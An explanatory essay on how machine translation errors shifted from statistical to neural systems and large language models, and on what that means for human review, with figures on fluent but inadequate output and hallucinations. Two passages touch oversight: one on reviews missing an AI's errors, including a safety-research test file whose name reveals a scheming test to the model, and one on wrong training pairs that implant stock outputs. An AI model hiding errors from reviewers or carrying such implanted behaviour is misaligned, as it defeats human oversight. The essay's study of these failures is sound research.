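# Reviewing AI output when its errors differ from human errors: the case of machine translation

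## Error profiles and what a review can catch

Where accuracy matters, a person often corrects machine translation output before anyone relies on it, which translators call post-editing. Like most people who check work, post-editors look hardest for the mistakes they have learned to expect, and their employers write review procedures around the same expectations. Those expectations can go out of date because the mistakes change with the software, which moved from statistical systems to neural ones and then to large language models in roughly a decade.

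Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, gave several systems the German sentence *Schaue um dich herum*, which means "Look around you". A statistical system, which assembles its output from phrase pairs learned by counting in translated texts, returned "Schaue by dich around." A neural system, in which a network writes the output word by word, returned "Take heed of your own souls." Anyone who reads English can tell that the statistical output is wrong, since half of it is still German. The neural output is a good English sentence, so a reader needs the German to find out that it translates nothing in the source.

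Koehn and Knowles made the test hard for both systems by training the statistical one on medical documents and the neural one on the Koran, then testing both on subtitles. Systems of either type trained on all the data translated the sentence correctly. The neural output was also not always more fluent than the statistical output. A neural system trained only on legal texts produced "Sughum gravecorn.", while the statistical system trained on the Koran produced "And you see.", which is grammatical but wrong.

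In these examples, a translation's fluency does not match its adequacy. Fluency is how natural and grammatical a translation reads, judged without the source, and adequacy is how faithfully it keeps the source's meaning. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a reader can judge fluency largely from the translation alone but must compare it with the source to judge adequacy. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." A translation that specifies whose proposal it was, when the context does not, may read very well but adds a fact that the source leaves open. In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) call output "fluently inadequate" when its fluency score is above one threshold and its adequacy score is below another.

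An error profile describes the kinds of errors a person or machine makes, how often each occurs, where each falls and how serious it is. For *LQM* (2026), six annotators marked the errors of six large language models that translated between English and seven Arabic dialects. Mistranslations made up 60% of the errors, additions 7% and missing content 6%. But the annotators used "mistranslation" for quite different problems, so the 60% figure is less informative than the others.

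Error profiles vary among translation systems and among the people who correct their output. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared three systems and found that Systran kept closer to the meaning of the source than DeepL or eTranslation did, but made more language and terminology errors. Among the post-editors, translators left more language and terminology errors in their corrected texts, while specialists in language technology left more errors of meaning.

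### Counting the errors that escape

What matters to the reader of a finished translation is the errors that remain after review. The detection rate is the share of errors of a given kind that a reviewer or tool catches. With one such rate for each type of error, the number that escape is a simple sum over the types:

errors that escape = Σ (number of errors of that type) × (1 − detection rate for that type)

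The following numbers are invented. Suppose a reviewer checks drafts by human translators and drafts by a machine. Each error is either visible on the surface, such as a misspelling, or an error of meaning in a sentence that reads well. The reviewer is as good at catching each type in machine drafts as in human drafts.

| Invented example | Errors in draft | Detection rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
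| Human drafts, visible errors | 80 | 90% | 8 |
| Human drafts, meaning errors | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Machine drafts, visible errors | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Machine drafts, meaning errors | 40 | 60% | 16 |

The human drafts contain 100 errors, of which 16 escape review. The machine drafts contain 50, of which 17 escape, so halving the errors in the draft has not benefited the reader. The reviewer is as good as before at catching each type of error, but the overall detection rate falls from 84% to 66% because a larger share of the machine's errors are hard to catch. At this mix, the machine would have to make about 47 errors or fewer to match the human drafts after review. For only 8 of its 50 errors to escape, half as many as in the human drafts, the reviewer would have to catch 82.5% of the meaning errors instead of 60%.

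The example deliberately holds the detection rates fixed. If fluent prose also made the reviewer less attentive, and the detection rate for meaning errors dropped to 50%, the reviewer would miss 21 errors. A change in the mix of errors and a drop in the detection rate can each make a review worse, and they need different fixes.

Real error profiles may differ less sharply than the invented ones. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in human and machine translations of the same news texts. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that records each error's span, category and severity. For English to German, the best human translation scored 0.75 penalty points per segment and the best machine translation 2.02. Accuracy errors accounted for 63% to 65% of the penalty in the three human translations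 and 69% to 76% in the seven machine ones. For Chinese to English, the human and machine shares were nearly the same, at 73% and 74% to 76%. At this coarse level, the machines of 2020 mostly made more errors of every sort, and accuracy errors made up only a modestly larger share of their penalty. The profiles could still differ more within categories, since a slightly wrong verb and an invented clause both count as accuracy errors.

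When some errors do more harm than others, each term of the sum needs a weight. Freitag and colleagues counted a minor error as 1 point (0.1 for minor punctuation), a major error as 5 and a segment too garbled to analyse as 25. If every visible error in the invented example is minor and every meaning error is major, the errors that escape review total 48 points for the human drafts and 81 for the machine drafts, although the two looked tied before weighting.

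The choice of weights therefore matters a good deal, but it is often not based on measured harm. Freitag and colleagues chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings of systems with the ability to tell the systems apart. The European Parliament, as a buyer of translations, has other concerns. Its Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets multipliers of 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one (one that makes the text unfit for use). It then multiplies by a weight for the type of error and divides by the length of the sample. With a type weight of 1 and a sample of 1,500 characters, a minor error deducts about 3 points out of 100 and a single critical error deducts all 100.

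The sum also optimistically assumes that every caught error is corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in United States food-aid payments, separates the two steps. In its standard case, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so AI-only review corrects 64% of the detectable errors (0.8 × 0.8). The simulation also includes types of error that the AI cannot detect. In the terms used here, their detection rate is zero, even if the AI flags 100% of detectable errors, so they all go uncaught unless another check finds them.

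### Kind, visibility and location

People who say that AI errors are unlike human ones may mean that they differ in kind (no person would make them), in visibility (nothing on the surface reveals them), or in location. Human errors tend to occur in hard passages and when the translator is tired, while machine errors may occur elsewhere. These differences are easy to confuse because a striking example often has all three.

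*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) reports a German sentence complaining that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. A neural system translated it as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." A human translator might misread a word in that sentence but is unlikely to write about a hotel instead. The English shows no sign of error when read alone, and the source sentence is not difficult.

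Other outputs from the same collection do not fit this pattern. One reads "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." No competent translator would write that either, but any reader would notice it. An error can be very unlike human errors and still have a detection rate close to 100%.

The reverse combination is probably more troublesome. Omission is one of the most common human mistakes, and a text with a gap in it can read smoothly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting with AI, contrasts a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, with a controlling authority that the draft fails to mention. Nothing in the draft points to the missing case, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find it. A translation reviewer can find omissions more easily because the source text shows what should be there. Whether an error is visible therefore depends on the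 check as well as on the error. A reviewer can't detect the Stockholm hotel error from the English alone, but comparing it with the German makes the error obvious.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which discusses AI systems that carry out safety research. They expect these systems to make some "alien mistakes" that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a test file scheming_test.py and so revealing the test to the model. Separately, they expect training on human approval to leave in place the errors that human judges miss. The file name is an odd mistake, but a reviewer who thinks to look can recognise it, whereas an error that survives approval training may be of a familiar kind and harder to see.

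### Safeguards built for human mistakes

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) give the best-known statement of the general worry in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They observe that societies have spent a very long time building safeguards against human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers start to make mistakes when they repeat one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appellate courts are also safeguards of this kind.

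Each safeguard is based on a guess about how people go wrong. In double-entry bookkeeping, the clerk records every transaction in two accounts, so a slip in one makes the totals disagree. This works well against slips, but it doesn't catch a transaction that never happened if the clerk enters it consistently in both accounts. Similarly, a check for grammar and spelling doesn't catch a fluent translation that is unrelated to its source.

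According to Schneier and Sanders, human mistakes occur at the edges of a person's knowledge, come in clusters, vary with fatigue and distraction, and are often accompanied by an admission of ignorance. They argue that large language models' mistakes are spread more evenly across topics and are worded as confidently as correct answers. If so, a reviewer can no longer use difficulty or a hesitant tone to decide where to look. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the point more strongly, claiming that AI systems err at rates and in patterns that reviewing their output does not detect.

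The claim about even spread now looks too strong. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight language models the same 160 short stories and asked them to choose between two possible explanations for each. The models mostly failed on stories that people also found hard. People scored 48.7%, about the level of guessing, on stories where at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% on those where at least three quarters succeeded. The overlap is partial in other tasks. Among 80 visual puzzles in *CREATE* (2026), more of the eleven models tended to fail the ones that people rated as harder, but people solved 26 that every model missed.

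Models that fail more often on hard items can still fail on easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested models released between 2020 and 2023 on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Accuracy fell as the items became harder for people, but the models also failed on some very simple items, and with one exception, no level of difficulty was free of errors. None of these studies concerns translation. If the pattern holds for translation, a reviewer who concentrates on hard passages will do better than one who picks passages at random, but will still miss errors if they skip the easy passages.

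Schneier and Sanders propose two remedies. One is to engineer models to make more human-like mistakes, so that existing safeguards work on them. They suggest that training on human ratings could help, with heavier penalties for less intelligible mistakes. The other is to build new checks for the mistakes models actually make.

Making errors more human-like seems a doubtful aim in itself. In the sum above, it helps only if it raises a detection rate, and it could well lower one. Writing about doctors and diagnostic models in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that a second reader reduces error only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. If the software mistranslates an idiom that the post-editor also misunderstands, the post-editor will approve the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues' point about approval training also applies to the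 proposed method, since human ratings penalise only the mistakes that raters notice. The method might therefore produce fewer absurd errors and a larger share of plausible ones.

Schneier and Sanders suggest a new kind of check, in which a reviewer asks a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combines the answers. No human expert would tolerate being questioned this way. The check should expose mistakes that vary from one run to the next, but not those the model repeats every time.

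## Which errors changed when neural systems replaced statistical ones

Neural systems replaced statistical ones quickly. At the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where research groups translate the same texts and people judge the results, neural systems significantly outperformed statistical ones in eight of the nine language directions they entered. A year later the best system in every direction was neural or partly neural, according to *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018). For a few years both kinds were in use, and researchers compared their errors type by type. Those systems are now obsolete, but the comparisons show how the mix of errors can change while overall quality improves. Much of the change comes from how the two kinds of system work.

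### How a statistical system translates a sentence

The standard statistical design, phrase-based translation, starts from a large collection of sentences paired with human translations. Software links the corresponding words in each pair of sentences, then collects pairs of phrases that translate each other. A "phrase" here is any short run of words, whether or not it is a grammatical unit. Osborne (2012) gives the rule in lecture slides: a phrase pair qualifies if at least one link joins its two sides and no link leads from either side to a word outside the pair. The system counts how often each target phrase translates each source phrase and stores the resulting probabilities in a phrase table.

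Koehn and Hoang (2012), in *Open Source Statistical Machine Translation*, work through the German sentence *er geht ja nicht nach hause*, "he does not go home". The phrase table offers several options for each part of it. *Er* could be "he" or "it", *geht* could be "goes", "go" or "is", and *nach* could be "after", "to" or "according to". The system starts with an empty translation, picks an option, adds it to the output and marks the source words it has used as covered. It may take source phrases out of order, which is how it changes the word order. One route to a good translation looks like this:

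| Source phrase used | Output so far | Source words covered |
|---|---|---|
| *er* | he | 1 of 6 |
| *ja nicht* | he does not | 3 of 6 |
| *geht* | he does not go | 4 of 6 |
| *nach hause* | he does not go home | 6 of 6 |

The system builds many such routes at once and drops the low-scoring ones to keep the search manageable. The score is a weighted sum of log probabilities from separately trained models. These include the phrase table, a model that rates changes in word order, and a language model that estimates how likely each output word is given the few words before it. A five-word language model, a common size, uses only the previous four words.

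The search ends only when every source word is covered. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a hard constraint, because the system must use each source word exactly once. Each piece of the output therefore corresponds to a piece of the source, but little ensures that the pieces fit together. A bad path through the same options gives "it goes yes not after house", which accounts for every German word but is obviously broken English.

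A system can cover every source word and still omit some of the meaning. Osborne's rule allows words that have no link, so a phrase pair can contain a source word with no counterpart on the target side. When the system uses that pair, it counts the word as covered even though the translation omits it. The problem was common enough that Huck and Ney (2012), in *Insertion and Deletion Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, designed extra models to counter the omission of content words.

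### How a neural system translates the same sentence

A neural system has no phrase table and no list of covered words. A single network estimates the probability of each possible next word, given the source and the words written so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

p(translation | source) = p(word 1 | source) × p(word 2 | source, word 1) × p(word 3 | source, words 1–2) × …

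A neural system adds a probable word, runs the network again, and repeats this until the network produces an end-of-sentence mark. Each word depends on everything written before it, not just the last four words, so the grammar usually stays consistent even between words that are far apart.

The neural systems of 2016 used a mechanism called attention to draw on the source text. For each output word, the network gives every source word a weight, and the weighted blend influences which word comes next. The weights for one output word add up to 1, but nothing fixes the total that a source word receives over the whole translation. A source word may therefore get almost no weight at any step, or a lot of weight twice. Tu and colleagues show both faults in one Chinese sentence about airports, where the system translated the word for "close" twice and left out the word for "be forced to".

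Suppose a neural system translating the German example has written "he goes". "Home" is a likely next word, because the source contains *nach hause* and "goes home" is a common English phrase. After "he goes home", the end mark is also likely, and the result is a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the source. A statistical system could also get as far as "he goes home", but *ja nicht* would still be untranslated, so the search would have to continue and might produce "he goes home not". A neural system can also add words in the same way. If "tonight" is probable enough after "he does not go home", the system can add it, although no German word corresponds to it. Any decent system would translate this sentence correctly, but the example shows which errors each procedure permits.

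Tu and colleagues addressed this by keeping a running total of the attention each source word had received and feeding it back into the network. The change improved translations significantly, but the total only influences the attention weights, so the system can still end a sentence with source words untranslated.

### Error counts on familiar text

The first detailed comparison, *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (2016) by Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, used 600 sentences from English speeches translated into German. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017), in *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation*, summarise its main results. Neural output needed less post-editing and had notably better word order, but its quality fell faster as sentences got longer.

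Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena extended the comparison to news in nine language directions: English to and from Czech, German, Romanian and Russian, and English into Finnish. For each direction, they tested the best neural and the best statistical system from WMT 2016 on about 2,000 to 3,000 sentences. Software classified the errors by comparing each output with a human translation.

| Change in errors, neural against statistical | Out of English | Into English |
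|---|---|---|
| Wrong word endings | −14.6% | −7.9% |
| Wrong word order | −12.8% | −11.9% |
| Missing, extra or wrongly chosen words | −0.6% | −1.4% |

Grammatical errors clearly fell, but the errors that most affect meaning hardly changed on average, and they increased in two of the nine translation directions. The last row is hard to interpret because the software could not reliably separate missing words from extra or badly chosen ones, so a rise in one type could hide a fall in another. The software also counted any difference from a single human translation as an error, including acceptable synonyms.

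Klubička and colleagues avoided both problems by having people mark the errors. Two annotators examined 100 English news sentences, each translated into Croatian by three systems trained on the same data: a plain phrase-based system, a "factored" phrase-based system with added grammatical information, and a neural system. The counts below combine both annotators and give the number of words with an error.

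| Error type | Phrase-based | Factored | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1,010 | 809 | 469 |
| All accuracy errors | 369 | 291 | 266 |
| Mistranslation | 289 | 230 | 197 |
| Omission | 35 | 23 | 49 |
| Addition | 22 | 19 | 13 |
| Left untranslated | 23 | 19 | 6 |
| Grammatical agreement | 370 | 276 | 102 |
| Word order | 84 | 64 | 22 |
| Unintelligible | 46 | 47 | 0 |

The neural system made 54% fewer errors than the plain phrase-based one. Accuracy errors fell by only 28%, while all other errors fell by 68%, from 641 to 203. The share of errors that were accuracy errors therefore rose from 37% to 57%. A post-editor trained on statistical output would have learned to look for untranslated words, jumbled order and wrong endings, which became scarce in neural output.

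The agreement errors show the effect of the short-range language model. In one of Klubička and colleagues' examples, a seven-word clause separates the feminine subject, *jedinica* ("unit"), from its verb, which wrongly has a masculine ending. A model that considers only five words at a time cannot connect the two. Adding grammatical information to the phrase-based system cut agreement errors within phrases by about 38% but those across a sentence by only about 4%. The neural system cut errors within phrases by about 86% and those across a sentence by about 66%.

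The annotators also agreed less about the neural output, even though they had both the source and a human translation in front of them. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained any error was 0.80 for the phrase-based system and 0.51 for the neural one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Klubička and colleagues suspect that the errors in fluent sentences were less clear-cut and harder to detect, although they warn against making too much of the comparison. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020) cites a similar observation, that mistranslations and omissions are particularly hard for users of neural systems because they often occur in text that reads fluently.

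Even the annotation scheme had been designed around the errors of older systems. In the first version of the study, *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), Klubička and colleagues remark that their detailed fluency categories were of little use because the neural output was so fluent. The most common neural error fell under "mistranslation", a vague category they had not subdivided.

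On these counts, the shift probably did not make neural output worse after review. Suppose reviewers miss only accuracy errors, and miss 40% of the 369 in phrase-based output. About 148 would remain. For as many to remain in the neural output, reviewers would have to miss more than 55% of its 266 accuracy errors. Reviewers' attention could drop that much, but the change in the mix of errors would not be enough on its own to make the reviewed output worse.

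### Omissions and additions

Omissions are the main exception to the general improvement. In the Croatian study they rose from 35 to 49, but only the difference from the factored system's 23 was marked as statistically significant. Klubička and colleagues suggest that the neural system tended to sacrifice completeness for fluency. They also report that Castilho and colleagues found more omissions in neural translations of Chinese patents into English, and more sentence-structure errors in statistical ones.

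Koehn and Knowles made a larger count of dropped words, comparing two German-English systems that both scored 34.5 on BLEU, an automatic score out of 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Of 64,379 source words, the neural system dropped an estimated 3,769 (5.9%) and the statistical system 2,274 (3.5%). The estimates come from software that matches source words to output words, and not every dropped word matters to the meaning. Omission was worse in longer sentences. In a separate English-Spanish test, neural translations of sentences with 80 or more word pieces were only 0.86 times as long as they should have been, while the statistical ones were about the right length.

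By contrast, the Croatian annotators marked fewer additions in neural output than in phrase-based output. Neural systems can produce fluent additions, but a well-trained system does not seem to have produced many when translating the kind of text it was trained on.

A small medical study shows the same pattern for omissions and a large improvement in other accuracy errors. For *What Do Post-Editors Correct?* (2021), Álvarez-Vidal, Oliver and Badia trained a statistical and a neural system on the same medical texts and used both to translate 41 segments of an English paper on cancer treatment into Spanish. Two professional translators post-edited each version, and one of the researchers then classified every change.

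| Corrections, average of two post-editors | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| All accuracy errors | 59 | 35.5 |
| Mistranslation | 29 | 18.5 |
| Omission | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Addition | 8.5 | 8 |
| Left untranslated | 15 | 0 |
| Terminology | 15 | 30.5 |
| All corrections | 149 | 141 |

The neural output also had fewer critical errors, which the study defines as those with major effects on meaning that can endanger health or safety. The two post-editors of the statistical version corrected 11 and 13 critical errors, while the two post-editors of the neural version corrected 5 and 6. This is evidence against any simple claim that neural systems replaced many harmless errors with a few dangerous ones. According to the article's discussion, omissions also fell, but its counts show a rise. In one of its examples, the statistical system left out "long-term" when it translated "overall long-term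 survival rate" as *la supervivencia global*.

The pilot is too small to settle much. The difference in total corrections was not statistically significant, and the two people who corrected the same statistical output made 94 and 204 changes. Counting corrections also leaves out every error the post-editors failed to notice, so if they overlooked more errors in fluent sentences, the neural system would look better than it was.

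### Unfamiliar text

The two kinds of system differed most when the text was unlike their training data. Koehn and Knowles tested a German phrase meaning "police closed in on him", whose verb, *einkesselte*, was not in either system's training data. The statistical system copied the verb into its output, giving "police einkesselte him", while the neural system wrote "police stabbed him." A reader can see that the first translation is incomplete, but could easily believe the second, which reports a stabbing that never happened. Yet the neural system translated more unseen words correctly overall, 60.1% against 53.2%.

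When a whole text was unlike the training data, the neural systems of 2017 usually did worse overall than statistical ones. Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of system on medical documents and tested them on legal ones. The neural system scored 3.9 on BLEU and the statistical system scored 10.2. Very small training sets had a similar effect. A neural system trained on about a thousandth of the available English-Spanish data translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish that means roughly "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination".

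Two years later, neural systems had caught up with statistical ones on the overall score but still failed in a different way. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained neural and statistical German-English systems on medical text and tested them on software manuals, the Koran, laws and subtitles. The neural system averaged 11.7 BLEU and the statistical one 11.8. The lead author then judged the fluency and adequacy of 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them.

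| Share of translations that were inadequate but at least partly fluent | Medical text | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2% | 2% |
| Statistical | 1% | 4% |
| Neural | 2% | 35% |

On medical text, the neural rate was no higher than the rate for human translations, so it may just be noise in the judgements. On the other domains, the gap was very large. In one case, the German for "But be subtle about it" became "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". Müller and colleagues explain that a neural translation system is in effect a language model guided by a representation of the source. If the source is too unlike the training data, this guidance can fail, and the system can produce fluent text in the style of the training data instead.

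These results also show how many inadequate translations a reader could catch without knowing German. Müller and colleagues judged 57% of the statistical translations outside the medical domain inadequate, and 84% of the neural ones. Only about 7% of the inadequate statistical translations were at least partly fluent, so a reader could have spotted nearly all of them from the bad English. About 42% of the inadequate neural translations were at least partly fluent. Two systems with the same BLEU score would therefore need quite different reviews. This evidence comes from one judge and a deliberately severe test. When the training data included every domain, the neural system moved ahead on the same four kinds of text, with an average BLEU score of 35.4 against 30.1 for the statistical system.

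### Measuring fluent but inadequate output

Most users would have met the problem in far fewer than a third of translations. Martindale and colleagues tried to measure how common it was in less extreme conditions. They built 36 systems that translated into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. Each language had three statistical and three neural systems, trained on general text such as subtitles and news, on transcripts of TED talks, or on general text and then adapted to the talks. All 36 translated the same 1,982 segments from TED talks.

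Checking some 70,000 translations by hand was impractical, so the researchers automated both judgements. For fluency, they scored how predictable each word was from the four words before it, relative to how common the word is in general, and averaged over the middle half of the scores in each segment. They set the threshold so that 90% of human translations would pass. For adequacy they compared the output with a human translation in two ways and counted it as inadequate only if it failed both. The first was BLEU. The second was a measure of their own that groups words with similar meanings into clusters and treats the number of clusters, I, as the amount of information in a text:

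similarity = (I(output) + I(human) − I(both pooled)) / I(both pooled)

If the output and the human translation each form five clusters and still form five when pooled, the similarity is 1. If pooling gives ten clusters, the two translations share none and the similarity is 0. To set the thresholds, the researchers paired sentences at random and chose the values at which 99% of these mismatched pairs would fail.

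The rate of fluently inadequate output was below 2% for all 36 systems. It was consistently higher for neural systems than for statistical ones, even when their BLEU scores were similarly low. The neural Chinese system trained only on general text had the highest rate. Adapting systems to the talks reduced these errors much more for Chinese than for Korean.

The systems' translations of one Chinese segment show what the measure detects. The segment means "Crow parents also teach their children these kinds of skills."

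| Training data | Statistical output | Neural output |
|---|---|---|
| General text | "parents also teach their children the skills like this?" | "I'm afraid I'm not going to have to go to bed." |
| TED talks | "parents crow can also teach our kids that the skills that." | "and the crow parents taught their kids like this." |
| General text, then talks | "the parents teach their children such skills." | "and their parents also taught their children how to do it." |

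Only the sentence about going to bed counted as fluently inadequate. But three of the other five outputs omit the crows, and two of those three came from statistical systems. The measure could not detect the omission because the human English version used for comparison doesn't mention crows either, since the speaker had left them to be understood from context.

The 2% figure is therefore best read as a rate for output that has almost nothing to do with the source. A translation that drops the word "not" shares nearly all its words with a correct one and would easily pass as adequate. The fluency score was also weak. When Martindale and colleagues tested it against human judgements, 61% of the segments it labelled fluent were fluent, compared with 57% of all segments. They expect that it overcounted fluent segments, which would instead make the true rates lower than reported.

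The comparison between the two kinds of system looks more reliable than the rates themselves. The fluency score came from a language model much like the ones inside the statistical systems. This should have made statistical output look more fluent and raised its error rate, but the neural systems still had higher error rates.

Martindale and colleagues' rates do not contradict Müller and colleagues' 35%. Systems trained on subtitles and news were far better prepared for TED talks than systems trained on medical documents were for the Koran. Also, a human judge can call a translation inadequate even when it shares many words with the correct one.

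### Errors in current systems

General-purpose language models now do much of the work these neural systems did. They also write one word at a time and stop at an end mark, so they have no built-in check that they have translated the whole source. But their training data is so broad that text as unfamiliar to them as the Koran was to a medical system must now be rare, at least in widely used languages.

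Mistranslation remains the largest category in recent counts, at 42% of errors in the Croatian neural output and 60% in the *LQM* study of large language models. The Croatian system's omissions outnumbered its additions by almost four to one, whereas in *LQM* additions were slightly more common than omissions. The studies differ in languages, annotation schemes and units of counting, so this difference is weak evidence of a trend. Still, it suggests that a reviewer of current output should check for added content as carefully as for missing content.

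## Detached hallucinations and fluent additions: kinds, causes and frequency

Added content ranges from one adjective to a whole sentence unrelated to the source. Research on neural systems concentrated on the extreme cases, called hallucinations. Large language models produce few of these in widely used languages, but they make small additions that are harder to judge. They also sometimes refuse or comment instead of translating.

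Guerreiro and colleagues define a hallucination by its detachment from the source. They do not count a wrong name or date, however harmful, because it still corresponds to something in the source. They do not count omissions either. That leaves three kinds:

- An oscillatory hallucination wrongly repeats words or phrases, like the sentence about aporia quoted earlier.
- A strongly detached hallucination is fluent and mostly unrelated to the source but keeps some trace of it, as the sentence about the hotel keeps Stockholm.
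- A fully detached hallucination keeps nothing. In one example, the German invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows, breathe deeply and marvel. The system produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

The sentence about the staff would fit well in a hotel brochure, and the surrounding text makes a reviewer who reads only the English less likely to suspect an error.

### How often neural systems hallucinate

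Guerreiro and colleagues had to search for hallucinations to get enough to study. They trained a German-English system on two thirds of a public collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs, then translated about 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third. They ranked the translations by several automatic warning signs, such as low confidence. For most signs, they took the 250 worst-ranked translations and another 250 from the worst-ranked 0.4%. Professional translators judged the resulting 3,415 translations and found 2,048 correct, 1,073 with lesser errors and 294 hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 86 were oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached.

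Hallucinations made up 9% of the sample, but this is not the natural rate, because the researchers chose the outputs most likely to be wrong. At least 294 of about 1.3 million translations were hallucinations, a minimum rate of 0.02%, or one in roughly 4,400. The true rate is almost certainly higher, since the translators read only a fraction of the suspicious outputs.

Other estimates are higher but come from different conditions. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier rates of 0.2% to 2% on familiar kinds of text, from studies with noisier or smaller training sets or weaker systems. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues translated 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese and checked the outputs that two automatic detectors both flagged. One pair of detectors flagged 12, of which 10 were real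 hallucinations, which gives another minimum rate of 0.1%.

At rates like these, a post-editor could correct hundreds or thousands of sentences without coming across a hallucination. People who learn from experience which mistakes to expect would get very little practice with hallucinations.

### Small changes to the source

Lee and colleagues (2018) found that a trivial change to a sentence can trigger a hallucination. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) describes their test and uses a version of it. The researcher translates a sentence, adds one common word at the front and translates it again. The second translation counts as a hallucination if the first was acceptable and the two share almost no words.

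Ordinary typing errors can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues deleted a few letters from an English passage about how the organisation Republicans Abroad was not going to hold an election. Their system had translated the original passage well, but it turned the misspelled version into a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to keep or delete comments, which reads like website boilerplate.

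Raunak and colleagues suspected that this happens mainly with sentences that a system has memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten German-English systems on different random parts of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs. For each pair they calculated:

memorisation = average score of systems trained with the pair − average score of systems trained without it

The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the output matches the human translation. One pair has "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" as its source and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" as its translation. Its memorisation value was 0.94, so systems trained on the pair reproduced the translation almost perfectly, and systems not trained on it got almost nothing right.

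The researchers then put each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and in front of 100 random ones. Of the memorised sentences, 51 led to a hallucination at least once, compared with 1 of the random sentences. When they measured memorisation by exact matches only, the counts were closer, at 8 and 4.

This is good evidence that memorised sentences are fragile. But several of the most memorised were also odd and repetitive in form, which alone might make them fragile. The test also used only sentences from the training data, which users will rarely submit word for word.

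A small change can also remove a hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 suspicious outputs, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the alternative with the best automatic score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two-thirds. They conclude that most hallucinations arise by chance in a particular run. If so, the repeated questioning that Schneier and Sanders propose should expose many of them. Fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair, which suggests a more lasting fault.

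### Bad sentence pairs in the training data

Bad training data is one possible lasting fault. Developers collect much of their training text from the web with software that pairs sentences with their translations, sometimes wrongly. Raunak and colleagues imitated this by adding 21,000 wrong pairs to 160,000 good ones in four different patterns. They tested each resulting system on the same 21 German sentences.

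| Wrong pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| Many sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7 hallucinations |
| Many sources that share a few wrong translations | 9 hallucinations; 8 outputs copied a training sentence exactly |
| A few sources, each with many wrong translations | 16 oscillatory hallucinations |
| A few sources, each with one wrong translation, repeated | All 21 wrong translations reproduced exactly |

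The last two rows are less surprising because those systems had trained on the 21 German sentences. The system in the row with shared translations had not trained on the test sentences, yet it gave 8 of them a stock answer. The effects were weaker from English into German, where shared translations led to 2 hallucinations and sources with many translations led to 10.

Average quality hardly changed. On an ordinary German-English test set, the system without wrong pairs scored 33.65 BLEU and the other four scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A buyer comparing the systems by these scores would not have noticed the problem.

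In their more natural setting, Guerreiro and colleagues found 44 unique translations among the fully detached hallucinations. Only 4 were exact copies of training sentences, which suggests that stock answers are not the usual cause, since they should produce many exact copies. But the outputs contained long stretches of text that were frequent in the training data. These hallucinations therefore still seem to come from the training data, although a developer who searched it for the exact sentence would usually not find it.

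Developers also train translation systems on the output of other systems, which can multiply hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues retranslated their original training sentences with the system that had learned shared wrong translations. An automatic count of likely hallucinations rose from 41 in the original data to 688 in the retranslated data. Even with a system trained without wrong pairs, the count rose to 120.

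### Reliance on earlier words and unfamiliar text

During training, a neural system continues from the correct earlier words, but in use it continues from its own, some of which may be wrong. This mismatch, called exposure bias, could explain how one bad word leads to an unrelated sentence. For example, after "The hotel is", a likely continuation is "located in the centre", even if the source is about train tickets.

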